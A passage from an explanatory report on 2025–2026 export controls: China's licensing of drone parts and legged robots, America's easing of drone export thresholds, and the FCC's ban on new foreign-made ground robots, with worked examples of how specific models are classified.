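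Some controlled parts still reached Russian arms makers. In July 2025 Reuters reported that a Russian state-owned company had obtained Chinese engines for its Garpiya attack drone through intermediaries, with paperwork that misdescribed them. The engine model produces about 37 kilowatts, and China has required a licence for drone engines above 16 kilowatts since 2023. The Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the exports. The engines may have left China without a licence application, which would be a failure of border enforcement, or officials may have approved their export, which would be worse for Ukraine because the control would then have worked as they intended.

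Other useful goods needed no drone licence. Russia and Ukraine now both fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, because an enemy cannot jam a signal sent through a cable. According to Chinese customs data that The Washington Post examined, China exported more than 500,000 km of fibre-optic cable to Russia in August 2025, a record, and little more than 100 km to Ukraine. Some of the Russian cable must have been for ordinary telecommunications, so the figure doesn't show how much went into drones.

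Both sides used drones on an enormous scale despite the controls. Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025, and Ukrainian factories still relied heavily on Chinese parts. The factories might have built more drones, or built them more cheaply, without the controls. There is little public evidence on price, and the effect of a licence rule would be hard to separate from the effects of wartime demand and larger production runs.

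### American drone makers as the target

China has put pressure on American manufacturers much more openly. In October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, the largest American maker of small drones, which had supplied some to Ukraine. Skydio lost its battery supplier and rationed batteries to one per drone for several months. China acted under its sanctions law, not the drone list, but the case showed how much damage losing a single part could do.

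In June 2026 China's commerce ministry added ten American organisations to its export control list, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones, Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports. Chinese exporters may not sell them any dual-use items, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026).

Announcement No. 34, of 5 August 2026, extended the pressure to the United States as a whole. According to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S.* (2026), officials will strictly review, case by case, every export to the United States of listed drones, key parts and related technology. Exporters can't use simplified licensing procedures for these sales. The ministry did not ban the exports or add anything to the list, but a Chinese motor maker with a regular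 American customer now has to wait for a decision on each sale, and neither company can be sure of approval.

The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, but the other measures taken that day suggest that retaliation was at least as important. Shenzhen's weekly trade bulletin reproduces the announcement alongside countermeasures against six American organisations over US forced-labour sanctions, and against an American laboratory that tests equipment for the US communications regulator. A Ukrainian news report, *China Tightened Restrictions on Drone Supplies to the US*, says the ministry also mentioned the American ban on certain foreign robots.

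The United States had already stopped most new foreign-made drone models from entering its market when China restricted drone exports. The newsletter chinatechbite argues in *The FCC Didn't Catch Everything* that the real target was the high-performance parts that American manufacturers still need. That is persuasive, because a company that builds drones in Utah to replace Chinese ones might still depend on Chinese motors. McNabb (2026), in *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains*, expected further difficulties for manufacturers already adapting to changes in American rules.

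### The American easing of 2026

The United States was meanwhile making its own drones easier to export. Its controls apply mainly to drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight, and depend largely on endurance, meaning how long a drone can fly in still air at sea level. Until January 2026, exporters generally needed a licence for any such drone that could fly for at least an hour, or for at least half an hour if it could also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h. Only exports to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom were exempt.

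BIS's first change, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), removed the licence requirement for drones with an endurance of less than an hour exported to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. It also let exporters send certain long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers to close partners without an individual licence if they reported the shipments and the drones could not carry 500 kg for 300 km.

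BIS expected the rule change to save only 30 licence applications a year, which suggests that the old rule was not preventing many exports of American drones. Either American companies were exporting very few of these drones or most foreign customers had stopped considering them, but the estimate doesn't show which.

The second change took effect on 13 August and went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) dropped the gust test and raised the endurance threshold for national security controls to three hours. According to the law firm WSGR, companies can now send drones below that threshold to acceptable buyers anywhere except Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Russia and the sanctioned regions of Ukraine.

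| Drone's endurance | Before January 2026 | From January 2026 | From August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes to 1 hour, steady in strong gusts | Licence, with three exempt countries | No licence for most Wassenaar members | No licence for most countries |
| 1 to 3 hours | Licence, with three exempt countries | Unchanged | No licence for most countries |
| 3 hours or more | Licence, with three exempt countries | Unchanged | Unchanged |

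The August rule is stricter for some drones. Models that fell below the old thresholds are now on the list, and anyone who sells them to China or five other countries, including Venezuela and Iraq, must check that they are not for military use.

BIS also kept its controls on drones with a range of at least 300 km, and on drones of any endurance that contain certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation sensors. According to a BIS statement quoted by the law firm Steptoe, the agency did not want adversaries to obtain such equipment by buying cheap drones with "easily-removable payloads" and taking them apart.

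On the same day, President Trump imposed tariffs of up to 100% on imported drones and parts, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026). Both measures were meant to help American manufacturers.

### Foreign availability as a test

The main argument for easing the controls was foreign availability. *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (Fox, 2026) explains that BIS considered the old controls ineffective because anyone could buy drones of similar performance on the world market. According to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), the administration had concluded that the requirements were hurting American companies without doing much for national security.

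Under American regulations, an item has "foreign availability" only if the foreign version is comparable in quality and the country seeking it can get enough to make the control ineffective. A similar drone in a Chinese catalogue does not qualify if China refuses to sell it to that country, or if the factory can make only 50 a year for a buyer who wants 5,000.

Suppose an American company makes two survey drones that cruise at 60 km/h and have ordinary cameras. The first can fly for 2 hours 50 minutes and the second for 3 hours 10 minutes, so their ranges are about 170 km and 190 km. Until August the company needed a licence to sell either drone to a mapping firm in Brazil. It can now ship the first without a licence but still needs one for the second.

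The first drone would also lose its exemption if a more powerful motor raised its cruising speed to 110 km/h, because it would then cover about 310 km in the same time and exceed the range limit. It would need a licence too if the company fitted one of the listed thermal cameras.

Any threshold treats some nearly identical machines differently, so the 20 minutes are a weak objection. Refusing an American licence has some effect on the Brazilian mapping firm only if nobody else will sell it a comparable drone. If a Chinese company will sell it one with an endurance of three and a half hours, the American company loses a sale and the firm still gets the drone it wanted. Three hours is BIS's estimate of the endurance above which comparable foreign drones are unavailable, and BIS will have to move the threshold again as foreign drones improve.

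Foreign availability alone does not justify lifting a control. Russia can buy Chinese drones, but BIS still restricts American exports to Russia, and few people would want it to stop. A government may refuse to supply an enemy's army even if that army can buy drones elsewhere. A drone can also be easy to buy while its best sensor is hard to get, which is why BIS could relax its rules on the aircraft and keep those on the cameras. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Drone Export Controls to Bolster Defense Industrial Base* makes the narrower point that overly strict controls can weaken a country's own defence industry, particularly where foreign alternatives are common.

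### China's new thresholds

In October 2026 China revised its own list, effective 18 November. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that some formerly advanced drones had become mass consumer products. This is close to the American reasoning, but the spokesperson could hardly cite foreign competition, since most of those products are Chinese.

Announcement No. 49, from the Chinese commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and two other agencies, also sets a three-hour threshold. Exporters need a licence for drones that can fly at least that long beyond the operator's sight. Exporters of drones that can handle strong gusts and have an endurance of between 30 minutes and three hours can register the details before each shipment, including the final user, and then export without waiting for a full review. China has kept the gust test that BIS abolished. Both governments took the test from the Wassenaar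 list, although China is not a member of the group.

A Chinese company with the same two survey drones could therefore register the first but would have to apply for a licence for the second. It probably could not use registration for an American customer, because the ministry classes registration as a simplified procedure and Announcement No. 34 rules out simplified procedures for exports to the United States. The October text doesn't cancel that rule.

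AFP reported the revision as a tightening. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes stricter rules for riskier items and easier procedures for common ones. The new procedure for ordinary drones looks fairly light, but it still gives the ministry a record of each shipment's intended recipient.

The long list of parts includes autopilots designed for drones, with no performance threshold. Motors are listed only if they meet all four conditions, including a power of at least 3 kilowatts and a speed of no more than 3,000 revolutions per minute. Those are motors for large drones that lift heavy loads. Small attack drones have weaker motors that turn several times faster, so the list doesn't cover them. The listed fixed carbon-fibre propellers are also far too big for these small drones.

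Customs officers can delay goods that are not on the control list. If a product comes close to a threshold, the exporter has to declare its specifications and mark it as uncontrolled. If officers question the declaration, the goods stay at the port until the officers are satisfied.

One entry in China's export controls covers know-how for directing unmanned land vehicles through natural language where communications are poor. It applies if the system meets five targets, such as completing at least 95% of its tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. China controlled some of the software knowledge behind military ground robots several weeks before its rules for legged robots were due to take effect.

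### Leverage and leakage

The evidence on whether the Chinese controls have been effective is mixed. Skydio rationed its batteries, some suppliers turned Ukrainian customers away, and American companies now need Beijing's approval for each listed part. But the European intermediaries, the Garpiya's engines and the half a million kilometres of cable cast doubt on the controls' effectiveness.

Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different buyers. A wartime army will pay extra, accept parts of uneven quality and buy through dozens of small traders, so controls may delay it and raise its costs without stopping it. An American manufacturer with a public name, a compliance department and a design built around one battery has fewer ways around a refusal. China's controls have probably done more to let Beijing choose whom to hinder than to keep drones out of the war.

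The evidence fits that reading better than it fits a strict attempt to keep Chinese products from both armies. Russia got parts more easily than Ukraine did, and in 2026 China directed its strictest review at the United States rather than at the country using Chinese engines in attack drones. But the trade figures can't show what Chinese officials intended. Russia shares a land border with China and has fewer alternative suppliers, so its imports would probably have grown under neutral rules too.

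China's leverage shrinks as customers find substitutes. Skydio looked for other battery suppliers after it lost its Chinese one. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered a first batch of 1,000 small attack drones that it said contained only Ukrainian-made components. But Ukraine planned to buy millions of drones that year, and components made in Ukraine can still contain imported chips or magnets.

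## China's export controls on legged robots

On 30 November 2026 China added high-performance robot dogs to the list of dual-use items that already covers its drones. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence for these robots, for some of their joints, and for software and know-how designed for legged robots of any kind. The commerce ministry and the customs administration set out the rules in Announcement No. 63, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet.

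The availability of robots from other countries hardly weakens this control, because a customer whom China refuses has few other suppliers. Chinese companies supplied more than 90% of the nearly 35,000 four-legged robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures quoted by Yi (2026) in *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？*.

### The thresholds for complete robots

The announcement defines a legged robot as a mobile robot that moves on one or more legs. It separates robots that walk on feet from wheel-legged robots, which have wheels at the ends of their legs. A robot of either type needs a licence if it reaches any of seven thresholds.

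| Characteristic | Robots on feet | Wheel-legged robots |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight at rated load | 80 kg or more with battery, or 65 kg or more without | Same |
| Stable operation | At 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below | Same |
| Communication | By radio set or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Maximum range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
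| Highest climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

The weight threshold applies "at rated load", which seems to mean that the payload counts. On that reading, a 45 kg robot rated to carry 35 kg would reach 80 kg. English summaries tend to leave that phrase out.

The communication threshold probably doesn't cover ordinary Wi-Fi, because the Chinese word it uses, 电台, normally means a radio set or station. If Wi-Fi counted, almost every robot on sale would need a licence and the other six thresholds would be pointless.

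The Associated Press's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026) calls the second type "wheeled robots", which is too broad because the rules don't cover robots with wheels but no legs, such as warehouse carts or delivery robots.

### Two conditions for joints

An "integrated joint" combines a motor, a speed reducer, a position sensor and the driving electronics in one unit. It needs an export licence if its maker specially designed it for one of the controlled robots, its maximum torque (turning force) exceeds 200 newton-metres, and its torque density (torque divided by the joint's weight) exceeds 100 newton-metres per kilogram.

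Eastmoney's *机器人出口新规发布* (2026) joins the two thresholds with "or", which would make the control much wider. A joint that produces 240 newton-metres and weighs 4 kg has a torque density of 60 newton-metres per kilogram. One that produces 150 newton-metres and weighs 1 kg has a torque density of 150. Neither joint needs a licence under the actual text, which requires both thresholds to be met, but each would need one if meeting either threshold were enough.

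The rule covers only joints specially designed for a controlled robot. Humanoids are not controlled, so joints specially designed for them are exempt however strong they are. The Russian writer Antipov argued in a headline that American robots have Chinese joints and that Beijing could now cut off the supply. That may be a danger for American makers of robot dogs, but the joint rule gives Beijing no new power over makers of humanoids.

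### Finished humanoids and the software inside them

A note in the announcement excludes one-legged and two-legged robots, unless someone can combine them into a controlled machine. The drafters were presumably thinking of modular robots, such as two-legged units that lock together into a four-legged one. The hardware rule therefore does not cover an ordinary humanoid, even one that weighs 90 kg and runs at 25 km/h.

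No such exclusion applies to software and know-how. Exporters need a licence for four kinds of software specially designed for legged robots: robot operating systems, simulation systems, platforms that coordinate robots with local and cloud computers, and systems for collecting data and training models. The controls also cover ten kinds of know-how: robot arms, dexterous hands, flexible joints, sensors, combining data from different sensors, motion control, task decisions, interaction with people, navigation, and coordinating several robots.

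Some of the controls cover robot fingers and were evidently written with humanoids in mind, since robot dogs have little use for fingers. The only research exemption is for motion-control know-how intended for basic research.

The announcement applies the software and know-how rules to "all types" of legged robots. A lawyer could read the Chinese phrase as covering only software made to run on every type, which would be far narrower. The more natural reading is that the rules cover any type. Stan (2026) reads the phrase this way in *China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December*, and Yi also expects humanoid makers to check their software separately.

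The ministry has not explained why it treats the robots and their software differently. The Associated Press attributes the exclusion of humanoids to their limited military potential. This is plausible for now, since a robot dog is better at carrying equipment over rubble. The ministry may also have had a commercial reason. Unitree earned 868 million yuan from humanoids in 2025 and 698 million from robot dogs, so a licence rule for humanoids would have affected its larger business.

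The software rule makes sense if officials were thinking about competitors as well as armies. A company that gets the training system can use it to improve its own robots, whereas buying a finished humanoid gets it only one working machine.

But a finished humanoid comes with an operating system and motion-control software. The announcement does not say whether software installed on an exempt robot needs its own licence. The exemption would have little effect if it did, so officials probably don't intend to require one. According to Yi, UBTECH said on 1 December that it understood the rules would not directly affect its business or products. On that reading, a foreign laboratory can still lawfully buy a humanoid and study the installed software, although it would need a Chinese licence to receive much of the same software separately.

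Software updates raise a similar problem. Unitree advertises continuous online updates for the B2, its large robot dog. Sending a new version of the robot's operating system to a customer in Germany looks like exporting software, but the text of the controls doesn't mention updates. If each update needed a licence, customers might wait weeks for a security fix.

### Five robots measured against the text

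Published specifications are enough to classify some robots, though the ministry has the last word.

| Robot | Relevant figures | Thresholds reached | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | Two legs, about 35 kg | Excluded as a two-legged robot | No |
| Unitree Go2 | Four legs, 15 kg, 18 km/h | None on these figures | Depends on the other figures |
| Unitree B2 | Four legs, 55°C, range over 20 km, 1.6 m jump, 40 cm climb | Temperature, range, jump, climb | Yes |
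| Unitree B2-W | Wheel-legged, about 85 kg, 55°C, range of 25–30 km | Weight, temperature, range | Yes |
| Boston Dynamics Spot | Four legs, 55°C, 30 cm step | Temperature, climb | Yes, if it were exported from China |

The G1 is the easiest case. It has two legs, and nothing in Unitree's specifications suggests it can join with another robot to form a controlled one. Its strongest joint produces 90 newton-metres, or 120 in the version for developers, so the joint would fall below the torque threshold even if Unitree had designed it for a robot dog.

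The B2 clearly needs a licence, although some of its figures are disputable. Unitree gives a top speed of more than 6 metres per second (21.6 km/h), but only in special configurations. *B2 Robot Dog*, a user guide (Kang Wei and Karthee, 2024), lists a safety limit of 3.5 metres per second (12.6 km/h) and a maximum step of less than 25 cm, compared with Unitree's 40 cm. These differences don't affect the licence requirement, because both sources list a jump of more than 1.6 metres and operation at 55°C.

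It is harder to say whether the B2's joints need a licence. The strongest joint produces about 360 newton-metres, which passes the first threshold. To pass the second, it would have to weigh less than 3.6 kg, and Unitree's product page does not give the joint's weight.

The wheeled version, the B2-W, is slower than its speed threshold, at 15 km/h, and can climb 40 cm, half the height required. But it weighs about 85 kg unloaded, which would be enough on its own to require a licence. Unitree gives its range as 25 km with a 40 kg load.

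The Go2 is harder to classify. iFixit's *Unitree Go2* lists a weight of 15 kg and a top speed of 5 metres per second, both below the thresholds. An exporter would also have to check its range, jump, climb, temperature limits and communications. The jump could be decisive, since the 60 cm threshold is less than the robot's 70 cm length. According to Eastmoney's headline, light civilian products are unaffected, but the text has no exemption for light or civilian robots.

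China has set its thresholds low enough to cover ordinary inspection robots similar to Boston Dynamics' Spot, which weighs 32.7 kg and moves at 1.6 metres per second, about the pace of a brisk walk. Boston Dynamics' *Spot* lists a maximum step of 30 cm and an upper temperature of 55°C, exactly the figures at which the Chinese control begins. Spot itself is American, so the Chinese rules don't apply when Boston Dynamics ships one from the United States.

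Unitree's A2, which a Russian distributor began selling in August 2026, may also need a licence. Lü (2026), in *机器人出口管制将实施，宇树等相关概念股走弱*, reports that Morgan Stanley's analysts think both the A2 and the B2 could reach some thresholds. Lü adds that a robot's classification depends on its configuration and rated load.

### Declarations, licences and delays

From 29 December, exporters must mark a controlled robot as a dual-use item on the customs form and enter its control code. As with drones, they must also declare the specifications of robots that are close to the thresholds, and customs officers can hold the goods if they doubt a declaration.

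The announcement doesn't define "close". A Go2 that runs at 18 km/h is 10% below the speed threshold, so a careful exporter would probably declare its figures. Customs officers could then compare the declaration with the maker's advertising and question a maker that advertises a 35 cm climb on its website but declares 28 cm.

Yi reports that Beijing's city authorities issued a guide to the procedure on 2 December. The commerce ministry should normally decide within 45 working days (about nine weeks) of accepting an application, not counting time for certain special reviews. It charges no fee, but the exporter has to classify the product, gather documents, and check the final user and purpose.

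The delay may matter more to smaller companies than to Unitree, although Unitree's shares fell 8% the day after the announcement. Unitree earned 43.65% of its main business revenue abroad in 2025, but Morgan Stanley estimates that industrial robot dogs make up only about 10% of its 2026 revenue, and that share includes sales inside China. More than 70% of the robot dogs Unitree shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and education.

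DEEP Robotics, another Chinese maker, depends much more on industrial customers. In 2025 it sold 681 X-series robots at an average price of 287,500 yuan (about $40,000), which brought in more than half of its revenue. Its foreign revenue grew roughly fivefold or sixfold that year but was still only 18% of the total. A power company that wants a robot on site by a certain date may not want to wait for a Chinese ministry to approve the export, and it will need spare parts later.

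### End users and resale abroad

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, requires exporters to submit documents showing who will use a controlled item and for what. The final user has to promise not to change the purpose or pass the item to anyone else without Chinese permission. If the exporter learns that the user or purpose may have changed, it must tell the ministry. An unlicensed sale can bring a fine of five to ten times its value.

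These rules should change how makers deal with foreign distributors. Unitree said it could not trace the M-81 in 2022, but it would have to name the final user of a licensed B2 before the robot left China. A distributor that wants to stock 20 robots before finding customers will have trouble providing that name.

False documents could defeat this, as they allegedly did in the American cases about AI servers. A foreign buyer can break a signed promise, and Chinese officials may have no practical way to punish a small trading company abroad, though they can put it on a restricted list and stop Chinese firms from supplying it again.

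The law also mentions re-export but barely defines it. The State Council's regulations on dual-use items, in force since December 2024, allow the ministry to apply Chinese controls to sales between foreign countries of Chinese-made items and of foreign products that contain Chinese parts or rely on Chinese technology. In October 2025 the ministry used this power to impose a requirement on rare earths that could apply to foreign goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese material by value. It suspended the measure a month later during trade talks with the United States.

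Announcement No. 63 applies to exporters in China. It does not require a German company, for example, to obtain a Chinese licence before selling a second-hand B2 robot to a customer in Poland, although the company may have promised not to resell it.

In April 2026 China restricted exports to seven EU organisations, including the Belgian gun maker FN Herstal. According to China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2026), the measure also forbids people and organisations outside China from passing them dual-use items of Chinese origin. So once the B2 is on the dual-use list, a European dealer who sells one to FN Herstal will break Chinese law.

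Listing the robots also extends other restrictions to them without a further announcement. For example, Chinese exporters will not be able to sell them to the ten American organisations that the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) listed in June. The tighter controls on dual-use exports to Japan will also apply. MOFCOM says it introduced those in January after the Japanese leader's remarks about Taiwan. One of Unitree's five largest foreign customers in the first nine months of 2025 was in Japan.

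Another State Council order, published on 31 July 2026 and in force since 15 September, lets officials bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they break export control or technology trade rules in a way that could endanger industrial or technological security. According to Shenzhen's trade bulletin, possible harm is enough, and the order sets no maximum length for these bans. Bans for some other offences last between six months and three years. Officials must normally give their reasons in writing, and the person can appeal, but there are exceptions for national security and criminal investigations.

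The order doesn't regulate resale, but it affects engineers who hold the know-how on the new list. Someone who explains a controlled motion-control method to a foreign customer may be exporting it even if no robot or file leaves China. The bulletin advises companies to obtain technology licences before they send engineers abroad for training or technical support. Unitree, AgiBot and LimX Dynamics will need to consider this because they have begun to license software or develop products with foreign partners.

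### Why China introduced the rules

A commerce ministry spokesperson said that armies could use the controlled items for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The ministry said the controls were meant to protect national security and meet China's non-proliferation obligations. It promised to approve applications that meet the requirements, and said it had told some foreign governments about the controls in advance.

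The military uses are real, and thresholds for climbing, range and extreme temperatures are sensible ways to identify a robot that could work in the field. This reasoning fits the software rules less well. A simulator for training a humanoid to fold clothes has little to do with bomb disposal, but the text covers it if its maker specially designed it for legged robots.

Rui Ma, founder of the analysis firm Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press that China wants to limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign militaries. She also thinks governments increasingly treat robotics as strategic, like semiconductors and AI. Her second point better explains the broad list of know-how.

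Retaliation is another possible motive, since the announcement came four months after the United States restricted new foreign-made robots. China has used export restrictions to retaliate before. MOFCOM described its June measure against ten American organisations as partly a response to a US list of alleged Chinese military companies. But the evidence is weaker for the robot rules, which apply to every destination and came months after the American ban. The ministry's August review of drone exports, by contrast, named the United States and came within days of that ban.

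The ministry doesn't have to choose between these aims now, because a licence requirement lets it approve a sale to one country and refuse the same robot to another. If its decisions over the next year or two become known outside the companies, they will probably reveal more about its motives than its statements have.

### American, Japanese and European law

The spokesperson called the controls common international practice. Licensing dual-use goods is common, but in 2025 the American, Japanese and European control lists had no entry for legged robots.

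The main American entry, 2B007, covers robots specially designed to meet safety standards for places with explosive munitions, robots hardened against a radiation dose above 5,000 grays, and robots specially designed to work at altitudes above 30,000 metres. Japan and the EU control the same kinds of robot because they, like the United States, follow the Wassenaar Arrangement's list. Nothing in the published specifications of Spot or the B2 suggests that either meets any of these criteria.

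A robot dog without an arm may not count as a "robot" under American export law. The regulations define a robot as a "manipulation mechanism" that can position materials, parts, tools or special devices in three-dimensional space. The drafters were plainly thinking of factory arms, though a lawyer could argue that a robot dog positions the camera on its back. A humanoid with working hands fits the definition much better than a robot dog does.

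Such a humanoid could fall under another American entry, 2B997, which covers robots that use sensor readings to generate or change their programs in real time. Exporters need a licence under this entry only for a few destinations, such as Iran, North Korea and Russia. For most other destinations, whether they need a licence depends more on the buyer and the purpose than on the robot. Armed robots and those specially designed for military use fall under separate, much stricter rules.

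The B2 can carry up to three Nvidia Orin NX modules as onboard computers. Nvidia advertises up to 157 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the best version of the module, or no more than about 1,260 units of "total processing performance", the measure used in the American chip rules. Under the thresholds that BIS set in October 2023, a chip neither designed nor marketed for data centres could be restricted only if it reached 4,800 units. An ordinary robot's computer is therefore far below the threshold.

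American parts can still bring a foreign robot under US re-export rules. This usually happens when parts that would need a licence for the destination make up more than 25% of the robot's value, or more than 10% for a few embargoed countries. A $1,000 American computer in a Chinese robot that sells for $13,500, the starting price of the G1, would be about 7% of the robot's value, below both limits. Special rules for Russia and for listed companies can apply even below these limits.

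American controls on robot software and know-how mostly depend on how the robot itself is classified, so they are much narrower than the Chinese ones. Published research and published software are generally exempt. In January 2025 BIS adopted a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the largest unpublished AI models, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations during training, far more than developers are likely to have used for a model small enough to run on a robot.

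In November 2018, BIS asked for comments on possible controls on emerging technologies, including swarming and self-assembling robots, but by 2025 this had not led to a control on legged robots. Every member, including Russia, would have to agree to a new entry in the Wassenaar list. The United States, Japan or the EU could still impose controls without the group, as China has done.

Japan and the EU can also require licences for unlisted goods when an exporter knows of certain military uses, or when officials warn it about them. A European maker of inspection robots might therefore need a licence for a suspicious order, but not for every robot that can climb a 30 cm step.

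### What the rules could prevent

The Chinese rules had not taken effect by early December 2026, so nobody could measure their results, but their wording shows which of the five gains from access they could limit.

Export controls are best suited to limiting the use of these robots. A foreign army that wants 500 B2s to carry supplies would need licences for all of them, a plausible end user and a supply of spare joints. But it could try to use smaller models instead. The Go1's advertised speed and load were so low that, on those figures alone, China's new hardware rule would not have covered it.

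The rules could also slow copying, mainly by restricting the help that Chinese engineers can give a foreign competitor. They do much less to stop the competitor from getting a sample, since it can buy a humanoid without a licence or look for a B2 already abroad.

Exporters need a licence to send a foreign company the G1's motion-control know-how, but the working program is inside every G1 that a customer can lawfully buy. How much the customer can extract depends on the robot's encryption, which the announcement doesn't regulate.

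Export licensing is even less of an obstacle to someone looking for a fleet-wide flaw, because Unitree's models run related software. A laboratory could learn something about the B2 by studying a G1, which is exempt.

The export controls do little to prevent tampering. An export licence lists the robot's buyer, such as a power station, but doesn't stop a dishonest maintenance worker from gaining access to the robot.

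## The US ban on new foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that may not receive new sales authorisation. Since then, no one can put a new foreign model on the American market without special approval. Four months later, China restricted which legged robots could be exported.

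### Why a communications regulator could ban robots

Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone may import, advertise or sell them in the United States. Robots need it because they contain radio equipment such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Under a 2019 law, the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, the FCC must list equipment once national security agencies determine that it poses an unacceptable risk. The FCC must then refuse to authorise new models of that equipment.

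The FCC therefore had little choice. A group of agencies convened by the White House sent its determination on 27 July, and the FCC (2026) issued its public notice the next day. It had already listed foreign drones in December 2025 and foreign consumer routers in March 2026, and it added foreign power inverters on the same day as the robots.

Earlier entries on the FCC's Covered List mostly named companies, such as Huawei. The robot entry names none and applies to a Swiss or Japanese maker as much as to Unitree. It also took effect at once, while the Commerce Department's rule on internet-connected cars concerns only links to China and Russia and phases in its prohibitions by model year, as Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* points out.

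### Which robots the ban covers

The definition covers much more than legged robots. It includes machines that can move or navigate on the ground, work at a distance from their operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. The machine must also have a sensor that perceives its surroundings, software that controls functions such as navigation or data collection, and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, which ordinary Bluetooth can provide. The software can run on the robot or elsewhere, and the definition expressly includes AI model weights.

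Warehouse robots, delivery robots and many household machines meet these conditions. An FCC spokesperson confirmed that robot vacuums do, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds*.

The ban exempts connected vehicles, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, regulated medical devices and fixed industrial robots. Other rules already cover some of these. Because fixed robots are exempt, the ban does not cover ordinary factory arms, although they can also have cameras and network connections. Evan Beard, who runs the American arm maker Standard Bots, has urged the FCC to restrict foreign arms too.

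### What makes a robot foreign

A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is a "domestic end product" under US government purchasing rules. To qualify, it must be manufactured in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029.

Humanoid makers will find this test hard to pass. The research firm Gavekal estimates that actuators typically make up 40% to 60% of a humanoid's hardware cost, according to a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA. If a robot's components cost $20,000, foreign parts must cost less than $7,000, but even at the bottom of Gavekal's range the actuators would cost $8,000. A company that imports them would fail the test even if every other part were American.

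The test covers only parts that go directly into the robot, so an actuator made in Ohio with Chinese magnets can count as American. Where the robot was designed and who wrote its software do not affect the result.

| New model | Needs special approval? |
|---|---|
| Humanoid made in China | Yes |
| Robot dog made in Switzerland | Yes |
| Humanoid assembled in Texas, with foreign actuators at 40% of component cost | Yes, under the 65% test |
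| Robot dog made in Ohio from American parts, with Chinese software | No |
| Foreign factory arm bolted to the floor | No |

The content test may have a large gap. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that the purchasing rules waive the test for commercially available off-the-shelf products, which could include any robot on general sale. An American factory could then assemble such a robot mostly from Chinese parts. But according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the FCC's published guidance applies the 65% threshold to robots without mentioning this exception, so a company would take a considerable risk by building a factory that relied on the waiver.

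### Approval by the Department of War

A foreign robot can still enter the market if the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) grants it a "Conditional Approval". Applicants must disclose their owners, suppliers and a full list of parts. They must also submit a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment, and later report their progress every quarter. Applications close on 1 January 2028.

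Morrison Foerster considers approval highly unlikely for a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers, even if it promises to build an American factory. Most companies that have won approval for other listed products are from the United States or allied countries. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Nikkei Asia that it was still unclear whether Chinese robot makers had any real chance.

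### Models already on the market

The ban applies only to new models. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), owners can keep their robots, and shops can continue to import and sell models that the FCC authorised before 28 July.

The FCC's general rules no longer allow even minor changes to listed equipment. According to Sidley, an authorised robot could not have received a simple security patch without special permission. The FCC granted that permission on the day of the ban. Until at least 1 January 2029, *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software and firmware updates that reduce harm to American consumers. It does not allow hardware changes.

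The chip maker Intel soon ran into that limit. *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company feared machines in its American factories would no longer get equipment updates. On 22 October the FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver to avoid "potential disruptions" for customers who depend on its chip production, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) describes this as the first waiver for hardware changes to an authorised robot. A small robotics company would find it harder to justify a waiver on the grounds of chip supply.

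### The government's reasons

In the determination, the agencies gave two main reasons. Dependence on foreign robots could let a supplier disrupt the American economy, and the robots' network connections could let outsiders spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

China's later export controls on legged robots have made the first concern more plausible. To support the second, the agencies cited three incidents, which K&L Gates summarises. Two are the 2025 Unitree flaws, one in the Go1's remote-access service and the other in the wireless setup of several models. The third, from early 2026, exposed "live camera feeds, microphone audio, and detailed maps of consumers' homes", according to the passage quoted in Deseret News' *FCC bans household robots* (2026). This incident appears to involve the DJI vacuum flaw that Sammy Azdoufal found by accident.

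Private researchers and hobbyists found these flaws, and there is no public evidence that a government used them. The concern is still not unreasonable, because if one man could find such a flaw by accident, an intelligence service could presumably find one too and keep it secret.

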